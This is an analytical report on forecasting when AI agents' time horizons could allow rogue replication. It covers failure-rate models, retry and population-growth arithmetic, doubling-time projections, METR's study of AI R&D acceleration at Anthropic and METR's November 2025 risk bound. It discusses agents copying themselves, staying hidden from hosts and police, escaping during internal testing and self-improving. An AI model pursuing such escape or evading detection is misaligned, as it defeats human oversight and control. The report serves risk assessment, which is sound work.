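The calculations below all assume, for illustration, that replication takes a skilled newcomer 40 hours, in four stages of ten hours each. The required horizon could be ten hours, the length of the longest stage, or 40 hours, the length of all four stages together. The difference is two doublings, or eight months at four months per doubling.

The longest stage is the right choice if the agent can save its finished work, notice when a stage has failed and retry it. An agent with a ten-hour horizon has only a 6% chance of completing all four stages in a single pass. If it can attempt each stage up to four times, and the attempts are independent, it has a 94% chance of completing each stage and a 77% chance of completing all four.

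Whether agents can do this depends on the feedback they get. Kwa and colleagues examined 32 failed runs by o1, an OpenAI model from 2024, and found that in half of them it had abandoned the task too early, either handing in nonsense or submitting an answer without checking it. They also found that agents in general struggled when they got no feedback on whether a solution was correct. An agent can clearly check some stages of replication, for example by testing whether the new copy answers a request. It has no such check on whether it is still hidden, because it may not find out that someone has noticed it until it loses its server.

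When mistakes go unnoticed, they carry over into later stages, so the forecaster has to use the length of the whole chain. The forecaster then needs to know how quickly an agent's success rate falls as the work gets longer.

### The constant-hazard model

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, asks why an agent that can do an eight-hour task can't do a 16-hour one, when the longer task might be two of the shorter ones in a row. He proposes that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of a task, with minutes counted in human working time. The chance p of completing a task of length t is then

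p = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% time horizon. It works like the half-life of a radioactive atom. An agent with a 50% chance of finishing Monday's work has a 25% chance of finishing both Monday's and Tuesday's. Doubling the length of any task squares the chance of success.

This pattern would arise if a long task were a series of small steps, each with an independent chance of failure, and the agent had to get all of them right. Dividing the task differently would not change the chance of success. The agent would be as likely to complete a one-hour task as to complete six ten-minute tasks in a row, or a 20-minute task followed by forty one-minute tasks.

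Setting p and solving for t gives the horizon at any success rate. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is a seventh, and the 99% horizon is a seventieth. Each further nine added to the success rate divides the horizon by another ten. Ord calculates that, with a doubling time of seven months, agents' 99% horizon reaches a given length about four years after their 50% horizon does. With a doubling time of four months, the delay is about two years.

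Ord plotted his curve over METR's results for six agents, beside the logistic curves that Kwa and colleagues had fitted. His curve fitted some agents better than the logistic curves did and others worse. Overall it fitted about equally well, although it has one adjustable parameter per agent instead of two. He ran no formal statistical test and calls the evidence "merely suggestive".

The ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons is a poor test of the constant-hazard model, because Kwa and colleagues calculated their 80% horizons from the logistic curve. The model implies a ratio of about three, whereas they reported ratios of four to six.

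METR's comparison of curves in March 2026 is a fairer test. METR removed one family of tasks at a time, fitted each curve to the remaining results, and checked how well it predicted the missing ones. The Weibull curve did about as well as METR's usual logistic curve. The Weibull lets the risk of failure rise or fall as a task goes on, and includes constant hazard as a special case. METR did not report results for the plain constant-hazard curve, so the comparison can't confirm it or rule it out.

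Human results fit the constant-hazard model badly. The people METR timed succeeded on about 50% of tasks that take an hour and a half. At a constant hazard, they would complete 6% of six-hour tasks and 0.4% of 12-hour ones, but their success rate was still above 20% at 12 hours. (Ord's paper gives 12.5% and 6.25% for these lengths, but his formula gives the lower figures, which make the contrast stronger.) Ord suggests that people may be better than agents at repairing earlier mistakes.

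He also points out that averaging could produce the same effect. If an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and nine hours on the other half, it completes 46% of three-hour tasks. Squaring that rate predicts 21% for six-hour tasks, but the true figure is 32%, because nearly all the successes at that length come from the easier half. The hazard could therefore be constant for every task even though the average success rates don't show it. This matters for forecasting because replication has its own hazard, which may be well above or below the average for METR's tasks.

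The model also assumes that agents rarely recover from errors, which may become less true over time. Kwa and colleagues found that repeating a failed action caused 12 of the 31 GPT-4 failures they examined, but only 2 of the 32 o1 failures. If agents keep getting better at recovering, their success rate will fall more slowly as tasks get longer than Ord's formula implies.

### What higher reliability costs

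Suppose an agent has to complete the 40-hour job 90% of the time. Under constant hazard, the required horizon is 40 × ln 0.5/ln 0.9, or about 263 hours. On the logistic curve, a 90% chance means odds of 9, so the required horizon is 40 × 9^(1/β). With an 80% horizon one-fifth as long as the 50% horizon, β is 0.861 and the result is about 513 hours. At other success rates, the same illustrative job gives:

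| Success rate needed | Required 50% horizon, constant hazard | Required 50% horizon, logistic |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| 80% | 124 hours | 200 hours |
| 90% | 263 hours | 513 hours |
| 98% | 1,372 hours | 3,667 hours |

If the horizon doubles every four months, raising the required success rate from 50% to 90% delays the forecast date by about 11 months under constant hazard and 15 months under the logistic curve. The choice of curve therefore shifts the date by about four months, less than the choice of success rate does.

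The logistic figure is also sensitive to the slope. The 90% requirement falls to 360 hours if the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, and rises to about 1,540 hours if it is a tenth, as METR's fit for Claude Opus 4.6 implies. METR found that reasonable alternative curves raise recent models' 80% horizons by up to 100% and lower their 50% horizons by up to 35%. Both changes narrow the gap, which would reduce the requirement. The low end of the range is therefore more plausible than the high end, although METR's data can't establish success rates as high as 98%, whichever curve is used.

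Some jobs do need very high reliability. METR thinks certain tasks are worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, because errors are damaging and hard to check for. Surviving for a long time could also require very high reliability. An agent that avoids a fatal mistake on 99% of days has a 40% chance of lasting ninety days, while one that does so on 99.9% of days has a 91% chance.

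The two curves also differ in whether dividing a job into stages changes its estimated chance of success. Suppose an agent has a 40-hour horizon and the job takes 40 hours. Under constant hazard, the agent completes each ten-hour stage 84% of the time and all four 50% of the time, the same as for one 40-hour task. Under the logistic curve, it completes each stage 77% of the time, and multiplying the four rates gives about 35%. Dividing the job into forty one-hour stages lowers the logistic estimate to 20%.

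Multiplying the success rates is a mistake because it treats the stages as independent. Each logistic success rate is an average over easy and hard tasks, so if the stages resemble each other, an agent that completes one is likely to complete the next, and its chance on the whole chain is better than 35%. If the stages require unrelated skills, 35% may be closer. Multiplying the rates raises the horizon needed for a 50% chance on the four-stage chain from 40 hours to 69, which adds about three months to the forecast.

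### Why low reliability might be enough

So far we have assumed that the agent gets only one attempt at the whole job. Someone who wants a working copy of an agent may not care how many attempts fail. If failed attempts use few resources and the attempts are independent, 20 attempts, each with a 10% chance of success, have an 88% chance of producing at least one success (1 − 0.9^20).

An agent that has to complete the 40-hour job only 10% of the time needs a much shorter horizon. It needs 12 hours under constant hazard and only 3 hours on the logistic curve, which falls more slowly for tasks well beyond an agent's horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours in February 2026, so on these illustrative assumptions the job was already within reach of an agent with 20 tries. On the logistic curve, requiring 90% success instead of 10% raises the required horizon by more than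 seven doublings, which would take about two and a half years at four months per doubling.

A population can grow with an even lower chance of success per attempt. As in Crawley and Tanaka's model, each copy only has to leave more than one surviving copy, on average, before it is lost. An agent that makes 30 attempts with a 5% chance each leaves 1.5 copies on average, and at that rate one agent becomes about 58 after ten generations. A single agent's line could still die out if the first few agents are all unlucky. Let s be the chance that it does. For the line to die out, each of the agent's 30 attempts must either fail or produce a copy whose line dies out, so s = (0.95 + 0.05s)^30, which gives s = 0.40. If ten agents start independently, the chance that all their lines die out is about one in 9,000.

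These calculations assume that attempts are independent, but the evidence suggests that they often aren't. Copies of an agent have the same weights, so they are likely to make the same mistakes. In the test on METR's own code, Kwa and colleagues gave three models repeated attempts at six problems. On three of the problems, every model scored zero on every attempt. On another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got full marks in all five attempts and GPT-4o got zero in all five. The models also failed in about 30 runs to add comments to ten files, one of the simplest problems for the maintainers.

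The GPT-5 system card, which OpenAI published in August 2025, has examples closer to replication. OpenAI gave its ChatGPT agent 30 attempts at each of five simulated network attacks. The agent succeeded once at one attack, which it had failed in all 16 attempts in an earlier test, and never at the other four. More attempts eventually produced a success, as the retry argument predicts. For the other four attacks, a 10% chance of success per attempt is unlikely, because the agent would then fail 30 times in a row only 4% of the time. With a 1% chance, it would do so 74% of the time, so the failures don't show that success was impossible.

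Long software tasks provide weaker evidence. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all five attempts at each of two projects that METR estimated would take a person over 20 hours. Going by its measured horizons, it should complete at most about 16% of tasks that long. If the attempts were independent, all ten would fail at least one time in six, so we can't infer much about correlation from this result.

One of METR's alternative models allows for correlated attempts by giving each task its own success rate, which varies around the value predicted from the task's length. With the amount of variation METR assumed, 20 tries at an average success rate of 10% produce at least one success 67% of the time, compared with 88% if the tries are independent. Real attempts are probably more correlated than this. METR's assumption implies that GPT-5 would pass every attempt on fewer than one in ten tasks near its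 horizon, but it did so on about a third. If an agent either always or never succeeded at a given task, 20 tries would be no more likely to produce a success than one.

A failed attempt can also prevent later ones. If each failure has a one-in-five chance of alerting someone who then stops the agent for good, the chance of at least one success in 20 tries at 10% falls from 88% to 36%. Being shut down can also stop a population of copies from growing. If each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the population grows only if each copy makes more than 20 attempts, on average, before it is lost. A hosting company that closed accounts after 15 attempts would therefore make the population shrink, and one change to the company's checks could impose that limit on every copy at once.

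The retry argument is therefore strongest for agents that run on open-weight models and attack many unrelated targets, because the next target may not learn of a failed attack on the last one. It is weakest for an agent that depends on a single bank account or hosting company. Agents may not need high reliability to spread between machines, but may still need it for rogue replication.

### Published thresholds

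METR has twice published a judgement on whether a model's horizon was long enough for rogue replication. According to OpenAI's system card, METR thought GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours 15 minutes, was unlikely to be capable of it. METR held this view "with some margin", and expected it to remain true after another improvement as large as the one from o3 to GPT-5.

In November 2025, METR judged that a 50% horizon below 20 hours would be too short for agents to pose a catastrophic risk through rogue replication or the automation of AI research. Twenty hours was its upper limit for what OpenAI's agents might reach in six months. Agents at that level would fail more than half the time on tasks such as the fault-tolerant model server. Unless their robustness improved, their 80% horizon would be about a quarter of their 50% horizon, and they would fail over 20% of day-long tasks.

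Twenty hours is therefore a lower bound on the required horizon. METR did not say how much longer the required horizon is, or that any horizon would be enough. Neither document names a horizon at which rogue replication becomes feasible, and no other published source is known to name one. Using 20 hours as the required horizon misreads METR's judgement and will probably give a date that is too early.

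The floor also applies only to rogue replication. Agents running on Qwen2.5-32B, a much weaker model than those METR was judging, had already managed assisted copying. And the floor depends on METR's view that a rogue agent must be reliable. Someone who believes that failures are independent and have little consequence could reasonably choose a lower figure for spread between machines.

### The one-month benchmark

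Without a published threshold for replication, forecasters often borrow the one-month horizon (167 working hours) because Kwa and colleagues had already projected a date for it. But they chose that horizon to indicate when AI might produce large economic value and be capable of catastrophic actions in general, and did not derive it from the steps of replication.

They gave two reasons. The first came from Richard Ngo, who argued in 2023 that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people who are given a month for the same task would be better than humans at writing large software applications, founding startups and making new scientific discoveries. Founding a startup resembles self-sustaining operation in that both involve earning money and paying for what one uses. But the AI Ngo described is more general than the one in Kwa and colleagues' forecast.

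The other reason was that new employees begin to be useful after about a month, once they have learned how their employer works. An AI with a one-month horizon might be able to learn an unfamiliar setting in the same way. That ability would help a rogue agent that had to learn a company's systems, but an agent that only copies files to a rented server has little to learn.

Kwa and colleagues could not rule out that an AI with a one-month horizon, even at 50% reliability, would be capable of catastrophic harm. That is a reason to watch for when AIs reach that horizon, but it doesn't show that such an AI could replicate, or that one with a shorter horizon couldn't. METR adds that a horizon of months is hard to interpret, because its test tasks are self-contained while most month-long human projects involve working with other people.

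An agent with a one-month horizon would complete the illustrative 40-hour job 85% of the time under constant hazard and 77% of the time on the logistic curve. Using the one-month benchmark is therefore roughly equivalent to assuming that replication takes a skilled newcomer a week and that the agent has to succeed about four times in five. If the job takes a month instead, the agent needs a horizon of about 520 to 840 hours to be as reliable.

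## Projecting a date

Once a forecaster has chosen a current horizon, a required horizon and a doubling time, one formula gives the date:

date = start + doubling time × log2(required horizon / current horizon)

The number of doublings is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the two task lengths. Going from 16 hours to 128 is an eightfold increase, which takes log2(8) = 3 doublings.

### From 16 hours to a month or more

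The projections start in mid-April 2026 from a horizon of 16 hours, METR's lower bound for Claude Mythos Preview. The table below uses three required horizons. One is the one-month benchmark of 167 hours. The other two are the horizons an agent would need to complete the illustrative 40-hour job 90% of the time, 263 hours under constant hazard and 513 hours on the logistic curve. The doubling times are METR's 89 days for models released since 2024, four months, and seven months, which is close to the long-run rate.

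| Required horizon | Doublings | At 89 days | At 4 months | At 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 3.4 | 10 months (February 2027) | 13.5 months (end of May 2027) | 24 months (April 2028) |
| 263 hours | 4.0 | 12 months (April 2027) | 16 months (August 2027) | 28 months (August 2028) |
| 513 hours | 5.0 | 15 months (July 2027) | 20 months (December 2027) | 35 months (March 2029) |

These dates show when the best agents' measured horizon would reach a given length if it kept doubling at a fixed rate. They are not forecasts of when agents could replicate autonomously.

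In this range, the projected date depends more on the doubling time than on the required horizon. Raising the required horizon from 167 to 513 hours adds 5 to 11 months. Lengthening the doubling time from 89 days to seven months adds 14 months to the first row and 20 to the last.

The starting point is uncertain too. METR's 95% interval for Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon is 8.5 to 55 hours. If the true horizon was 8.5 hours, every date in the table moves later by 0.9 doubling times, which is under three months at the fastest rate and over six months at the slowest. If it was 55 hours, every date moves earlier by 1.8 doubling times, or 5 to 12.5 months, depending on the rate. With a four-month doubling time, the agents would reach 167 hours between late October 2026 and September 2027.

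An error in the starting horizon shifts every date in a column by the same amount, but the effect of an error in the doubling time grows with each doubling. An accurate growth rate therefore matters more than an accurate current measurement when a forecast needs five more doublings, and less when it needs only one.

The 89-day figure predates METR's correction of March 2026, but this makes little difference. If the correction cut the newest horizons by the full 20% but not those of early 2024, the doubling time would rise to about 93 days, and the projected date for a 167-hour horizon would move by two weeks. Changing the task suite could matter more, so a forecaster who starts from a horizon in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues should also use that update's doubling time.

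### METR's projection of one-month tasks

Kwa and colleagues made the best-known projection of this kind in 2025. Their central estimate was that agents would reach a horizon of 167 hours in mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. To get the interval, they resampled their data, as they had for the doubling time, and varied the models included, the curve-fit settings and the human task times.

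The paper is inconsistent about where the range ends. The introduction gives mid-2028 to mid-2031, while the closing discussion gives an 80% interval from mid-2028 to mid-2030. The second is safer to cite because it matches the stated two-year width and has the central estimate in the middle.

Applying the formula to their best model, o3, gives a slightly earlier date. Going from its 110 minutes in April 2025 to 167 hours takes 6.5 doublings, or 44 months at 207 days each, which gives December 2028. The central estimate is about half a year later, probably because Kwa and colleagues extended their fitted line and o3 lay above it. Forecasters who start from the newest record-holder assume that its lead over the line is real, though part of it may be luck with the tasks, while those who start from the line assume that the lead will disappear.

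Kwa and colleagues also extended the faster trend of 2024 and 2025, which gave a 50% probability that the date falls in late 2026 or 2027. They had little confidence in that trend because it was based on only seven frontier models.

Their interval is narrow because it covers only measurement error. It leaves out future changes in the trend and whether benchmark results carry over to real work, which they said accounted for most of their uncertainty. Horizons have already moved ahead of the long-run trend. At one doubling every 207 days, o3's 110 minutes would have grown to about five hours by February 2026, but METR measured 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 that month. The later figure comes from a different task suite, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a factor of two.

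### Choosing a growth rate

Forecasters disagree about the doubling time mostly because they fit the trend to models from different periods. On METR's figures for Time Horizon 1.1, a fit to models from 2019 onward gives a doubling time of 196 days, and the time horizon reaches 167 hours in February 2028. Starting in 2023 gives a doubling time of 131 days and moves the date to early July 2027. Starting in 2024 gives 89 days and February 2027.

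A long window contains more models, so no single result can change the line's slope much. But it also includes GPT-2 and GPT-3, and training methods have changed since then, so progress from that time may not be a good guide to progress now. A short window reflects recent conditions more closely, but it contains fewer models, so one unusual release can easily distort it. Even the window starting in 2023 has an interval of 107 to 161 days, which spreads the projected date for 167 hours across six months.

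In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, describes how this choice misled her. On 14 January 2026 she forecast the longest 50% horizon that any model would have at the end of the year. The leading model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly under 20 hours by December. She knew the recent trend might be faster, so she raised her central estimate to 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40.

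Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. Cotra did not take that figure literally, since its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but she concluded that her forecast had been much too conservative. Claude Mythos Preview, at 16 hours or more, then passed her 20th percentile with most of the year left. Starting from the same five hours, the faster doubling times of four months and 89 days would have given about 49 and 115 hours by the end of the year, both above her 80% upper estimate.

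How forecasters select models within the window also affects the result. They usually keep only models that set a new record when they came out. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, notes that more frequent releases can then look like faster progress even if capability is improving at the same rate. To check for this, it repeats its analysis with three other selections. One includes only the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, another uses the best score available on each day, and the third draws straight lines between successive records. It then fits eight growth curves to each selection, the first of which assumes a constant rate. A forecaster could do the same with time horizons, and should distrust an acceleration that appears in only one of the four selections.

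The doubling time also depends on the tasks. When Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software faults, they got a doubling time of around 70 days, compared with 143 days on their own tasks for models from 2024. They traced part of the difference to people underestimating how long humans take to fix the easiest faults, which made weaker models' horizons too short and the growth too steep. At 70 days per doubling, agents would go from 16-hour tasks to 167-hour tasks in under eight months, but the underestimates account for part of that speed.

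*The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026), a more recent paper on whether companies will build their own software instead of buying it, finds that the 50% horizon has doubled about every 129 days since 2023. At that rate, the horizon would grow from 16 hours in April 2026 to 167 hours in late June 2027. The analysis is independent of METR but uses METR's data, so its agreement with METR's own estimate of a 131-day doubling time confirms the calculation but adds no new evidence about agents. Malo and colleagues call their projections an extrapolation and don't use them to predict what customers will do.

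For a forecast one to two years ahead, a window starting in 2023 is a reasonable default. It contains enough models to give a usable interval, and its doubling time of a little over four months lies between those of the other two windows, which can serve as the early and late cases.

### When each doubling takes less time than the last

The formula assumes that every doubling takes equally long. If each one takes a fixed fraction r of the time the last one took, and the first takes d months, then n doublings take

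d × (1 − r^n)/(1 − r)

Suppose the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before. Four doublings then take 4 + 3.6 + 3.2 + 2.9 months, or about 14 months, compared with 16 if every doubling took four months. If each later doubling takes 10% more time than the one before, the four take about 18.5 months.

Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives the usual argument for expecting doubling times to shorten. An AI that can plan and correct its errors well enough for tasks of several weeks should be able to use the same skills on tasks of several months. Going from one month to two would then require less new ability than going from one hour to two. Similarly, a person who can run a two-month project can usually run a four-month one.

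The formula gives an infinite horizon when extended too far. With r = 0.9 and a first doubling of four months, the doubling times never add up to more than 40 months, however many doublings there are, so the horizon would be infinite after 40 months. Kwa and colleagues accept that an artificial general intelligence could technically have an infinite horizon, since no task would be too long for it. But the date at which the curve reaches infinity depends almost entirely on r, which nobody can measure from a few noisy doublings. With r = 0.95, the limit is 80 months instead of 40.

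The shape of the growth curve has a modest effect over the distances in the table. If agents start at 16-hour tasks and the first doubling takes four months, they reach 167-hour tasks after 12 months if each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, 13.5 months if the doubling time stays the same, and 15 months if each takes 10% more. For 513-hour tasks, the figures are 16, 20 and 24 months. The choice of fitting window makes a larger difference.

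Progress could also speed up once instead of accelerating steadily. If the doubling time fell from four months to two and stayed there, four doublings would take eight months, much less than on the accelerating curve in the example. After the change, the trend would again be a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A single jump and steady acceleration are hard to tell apart soon after a change, but their forecasts diverge further with every doubling.

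### What could change the slope

Developers have been training models with rapidly growing amounts of computing power. Kwa and colleagues think that limits on this growth could slow the trend, although better algorithms might offset part of the slowdown. Suppose the horizon doubles twice more at four months each and the doubling time then rises to seven months. Agents would reach 513 hours in September 2028, after 29 months instead of 20. A forecast for 64 hours or less would not change, because agents would reach that length before the slowdown.

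Developers could also slow down on purpose. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a voluntary global slowdown in 2026. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump disagreed. If every leading developer stopped training for six months, the dates in the table would be up to six months later. If only one stopped, the best horizon might hardly change, because it is set by whichever developer is ahead.

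Kwa and colleagues name two other developments that could make the trend steeper, the automation of AI research and agency training, in which developers train a model to carry out long series of actions instead of only producing text. Agency training may already account for some of the acceleration since 2024. If it does, and developers have used up the easy gains, a doubling time estimated from 2024 onward would be too short for projecting the trend.

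AI-assisted research could have a more lasting effect because better models can help researchers produce the next models sooner, and those models can help even more. In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, AI systems develop their own successors without human help.

### METR's study of research at Anthropic

The most detailed outside evidence on this feedback comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic had defined a point at which its AI would speed up research enough to fit two years of progress into one, and said in August that its models had not reached that point. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, the company then invited METR to examine that claim.

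METR worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's account of the method and findings at length. Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, along with figures on computing power, training efficiency, staff numbers, code and spending on AI agents. METR also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic withheld a small amount of information it considered too sensitive.

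The central measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR found that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this and the other evidence, METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

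The estimate depends on models that the public can't use. Anthropic's earlier document on the Haiku 5.5 model reported a speed-up of 1.7 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes METR's higher figure to newer, unreleased models. The Indian Express lists three such models, which finished training between July and October. thezvi accepts that, based only on public models, someone could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the same rate, but thinks the internal models rule this out.

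METR plots horizons against public release dates, so a developer may have an agent with a given horizon some months before the trend line reaches it. The delay between training and release matters for forecasts of replication because an agent could escape during internal testing and replicate before its release.

#### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. Taken literally, this means that if Anthropic is now progressing at twice its old rate, it would be progressing at about 1.2 times the old rate without AI, because AI adds 0.8 times the old rate. METR considers the figure very uncertain and thinks that other causes played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

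It reached this estimate partly by ruling out other explanations for the acceleration. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Anthropic's computing power grew, but growth at the old rate would only have sustained the old rate of progress. Rodriguez reports that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted.

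Staff reports support the same conclusion but are hard to use. In informal polls, people using Anthropic's best internal model estimated on average that AI made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. If researchers write code 12 times faster but still wait a week for an experiment to finish, the next model arrives only slightly sooner. Staff also told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and does little research on its own, though METR saw signs that this would soon change.

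METR found no bottleneck in algorithms, data or computing power that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment, and it has little confidence in this conclusion.

#### Redactions and objections

Outsiders can check very little of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its highest-level conclusions, and it lists the important evidence it could not discuss. It adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* also reports disagreement within METR's team.

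Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He argued that details of what was driving the speed-up were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but thought it was hard to say exactly how much AI was helping. He promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

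METR raises two objections to its own estimate, according to Infobae. The index may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check. Progress between 2023 and 2025 may also have been unusually slow, in which case part of the speed-up is a return to normal. METR also thinks the estimate could be too low if automating more research tasks speeds up progress further.

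The choice of index may matter too. Todd found that Anthropic's index differs from Epoch's, and could not get a clear explanation. His best guess is that Anthropic's contains more coding and agent tasks, while progress in mathematics has more influence on Epoch's at the high end. He considers Anthropic's the better guide to whether AI can speed up research. It is probably also closer to the skills that replication requires, but this means it measures progress in one area, not in AI as a whole.

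#### What it means for the doubling time

Dividing METR's 89-day doubling time by 1.9 gives a useful early extreme for the forecast. METR fitted the 89-day figure in January 2026, mostly to models from before the acceleration, so the new doubling time would be about 47 days. Agents' time horizon would then have grown from 16 hours to 167 by late September 2026. However, the index does not measure time horizons, and nobody has shown that the horizon doubles each time the index rises by a fixed amount. The study also covers only one company. Nobody could have checked the estimate with METR's suite, which gives unreliable results above 16 hours.

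The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) puts the doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months. Starting from 16 hours, task length would then reach 167 hours between the end of May and late July 2027. The update came out seven months before METR's study, so it doesn't account for the unreleased models. Someone who accepts METR's finding and expects it to apply to other developers should treat four months as the slow end of the range.

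Ramez Naam, by contrast, argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that both the METR trend and the AI Futures Project's forecasts overestimate the length of research tasks that AI can complete in practice. Benchmark tasks tend to be clear-cut because a computer has to mark them, whereas most real work is messier. His main evidence is OpenAI's data on its own internal tasks, where the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart predicts.

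Four months of data from one company can't establish a new trend, and Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, which has released less detail than OpenAI. But METR's finding and his could both be correct, since METR's applies only to well-specified tasks. If they are, the gap between measured and real-world horizons is widening, and a forecaster can't correct for it by dividing every measured horizon by the same number. Suppose the measured horizon doubles every four months and the real-world horizon every eight. After 16 months, the measured horizon would have grown sixteenfold and the real-world horizon only fourfold. The real-world horizon would need another 16 months to reach sixteenfold growth.

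## METR's forecast of November 2025 and what followed

On 19 November 2025, METR published its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The report is the clearest published use of the horizon trend to judge the risk of rogue replication, because it sets out each step from the measured horizon to the conclusion. Rogue replication could happen before a developer releases a model, so METR's forecast had to cover what OpenAI might build next, including agents it might never release.

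METR's August judgement on GPT-5 had covered only further improvements no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5. METR later acknowledged that limiting a forecast this way risks being circular. Saying that models will remain safe if they improve only a little doesn't indicate how long they will remain safe. The November forecast therefore covers a fixed period, the following six months.

### Calculating the bound

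METR's forecast started from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 50% horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. That horizon was between the values expected from seven-month and four-month doubling times. METR had let the model process up to 32 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) per attempt, its largest allowance so far. Performance improved only modestly beyond 5 million tokens, so an even larger allowance would probably not have changed the result much.

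METR then projected the horizon forward in three steps:

1. It resampled its data many times, a method called a bootstrap. Each sample gave both a horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and a growth rate for OpenAI's models. Estimating the two together allows for the fact that an unusual set of tasks can distort both.
2. It moved the starting date back by 60 days, in case OpenAI had been running an equally capable model internally before the release. Every projection therefore includes two extra months of growth.
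3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projected horizons, the value that only one sample in 40 exceeds.

The result for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes. This roughly reflects seven months of growth, five from mid-November to mid-April and two from the 60-day shift.

| Starting horizon | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2 h 42 min (central estimate) | 5 h 24 min | 9 h 5 min |
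| 5 h 50 min (top of the interval) | 11 h 40 min | 19 h 37 min |

The calculated bound is therefore close to the result of starting from the top of the interval and assuming a doubling time of just under six months. Another month of growth, doubling every four months, would raise the bound to about 16 hours by mid-May, when the six months ended.

METR rounded this up to 20 hours. It believed most ways of extrapolating from its data would give an upper bound below that. It had chosen the 60-day shift before OpenAI told it anything on the subject, and confidential information it received later, which outsiders can't check, made it more confident in the 20-hour figure. In the table, 20 hours is just enough to cover a model at the top of the interval whose successors double their horizon every four months, but not faster growth from the same starting point.

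A 97.5th percentile is also less safe than it sounds, because a bootstrap only resamples past results and can't include a training method that nobody has used yet. METR made its forecast conditional on no exceptional algorithmic breakthrough or particularly large increase in computing power, and noted that it had been making such projections for only about eight months. If there were a 10% chance of a break in the trend, and half of all such breaks would carry the horizon past the bound, the chance of exceeding the bound would be about 7%, nearly three times the nominal 2.5%.

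METR didn't specify how large a jump would count as a break. If a model had exceeded 20 hours, it would have been unclear whether the forecast had failed or its condition had not been met.

### From 20 hours to "very unlikely"

Besides the bound, the argument depends on the claim that an agent with a 20-hour horizon could not manage rogue replication. That claim relies much more on judgement than the bound does.

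| Step in the argument | Basis |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has a horizon of 2 h 42 min | Measurement, with a wide interval |
| OpenAI's agents will be below 13 h 25 min in April 2026 | Calculation from measurements, if the trend holds |
| They will stay below 20 hours for six months | Judgement, partly from confidential information |
| They will fail more than half of tasks longer than 20 hours | Follows from the definition of the horizon, for tasks like those in the suite |
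| They will fail over 20% of day-long tasks | Projection from the 80% horizons of earlier agents |
| They will do worse in real settings than on benchmarks | Experience with earlier agents |
| Rogue replication requires reliability at much more complex operations, against active opposition | Judgement, without a direct test |

For the day-long tasks, METR assumed that the 80% horizon would be about a quarter of the 50% horizon, or five hours for an agent at the upper bound. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. At that ratio, an agent at the upper bound would have an 80% horizon of 3 hours 40 minutes. METR's assumption therefore makes future agents look slightly more reliable than the measured model, which is appropriate for an upper bound.

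METR gave five examples of tasks that would take an expert more than 20 hours, including rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it and writing a program for choosing when and where to stargaze. Two of the five were entirely hypothetical, and the other three were at different stages of development. METR had tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on two of those three, and it failed every attempt, though one attempt at the stargazing program got notably further than GPT-5 had.

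METR's conclusion depends mostly on the last row of the table. METR thought it unlikely that OpenAI's on-trend agents could manage rogue replication, because a rogue agent would face the police and fraud-prevention teams. It changed this to "very unlikely" after also allowing for the gap between benchmarks and practice, but gave no probability for either phrase.

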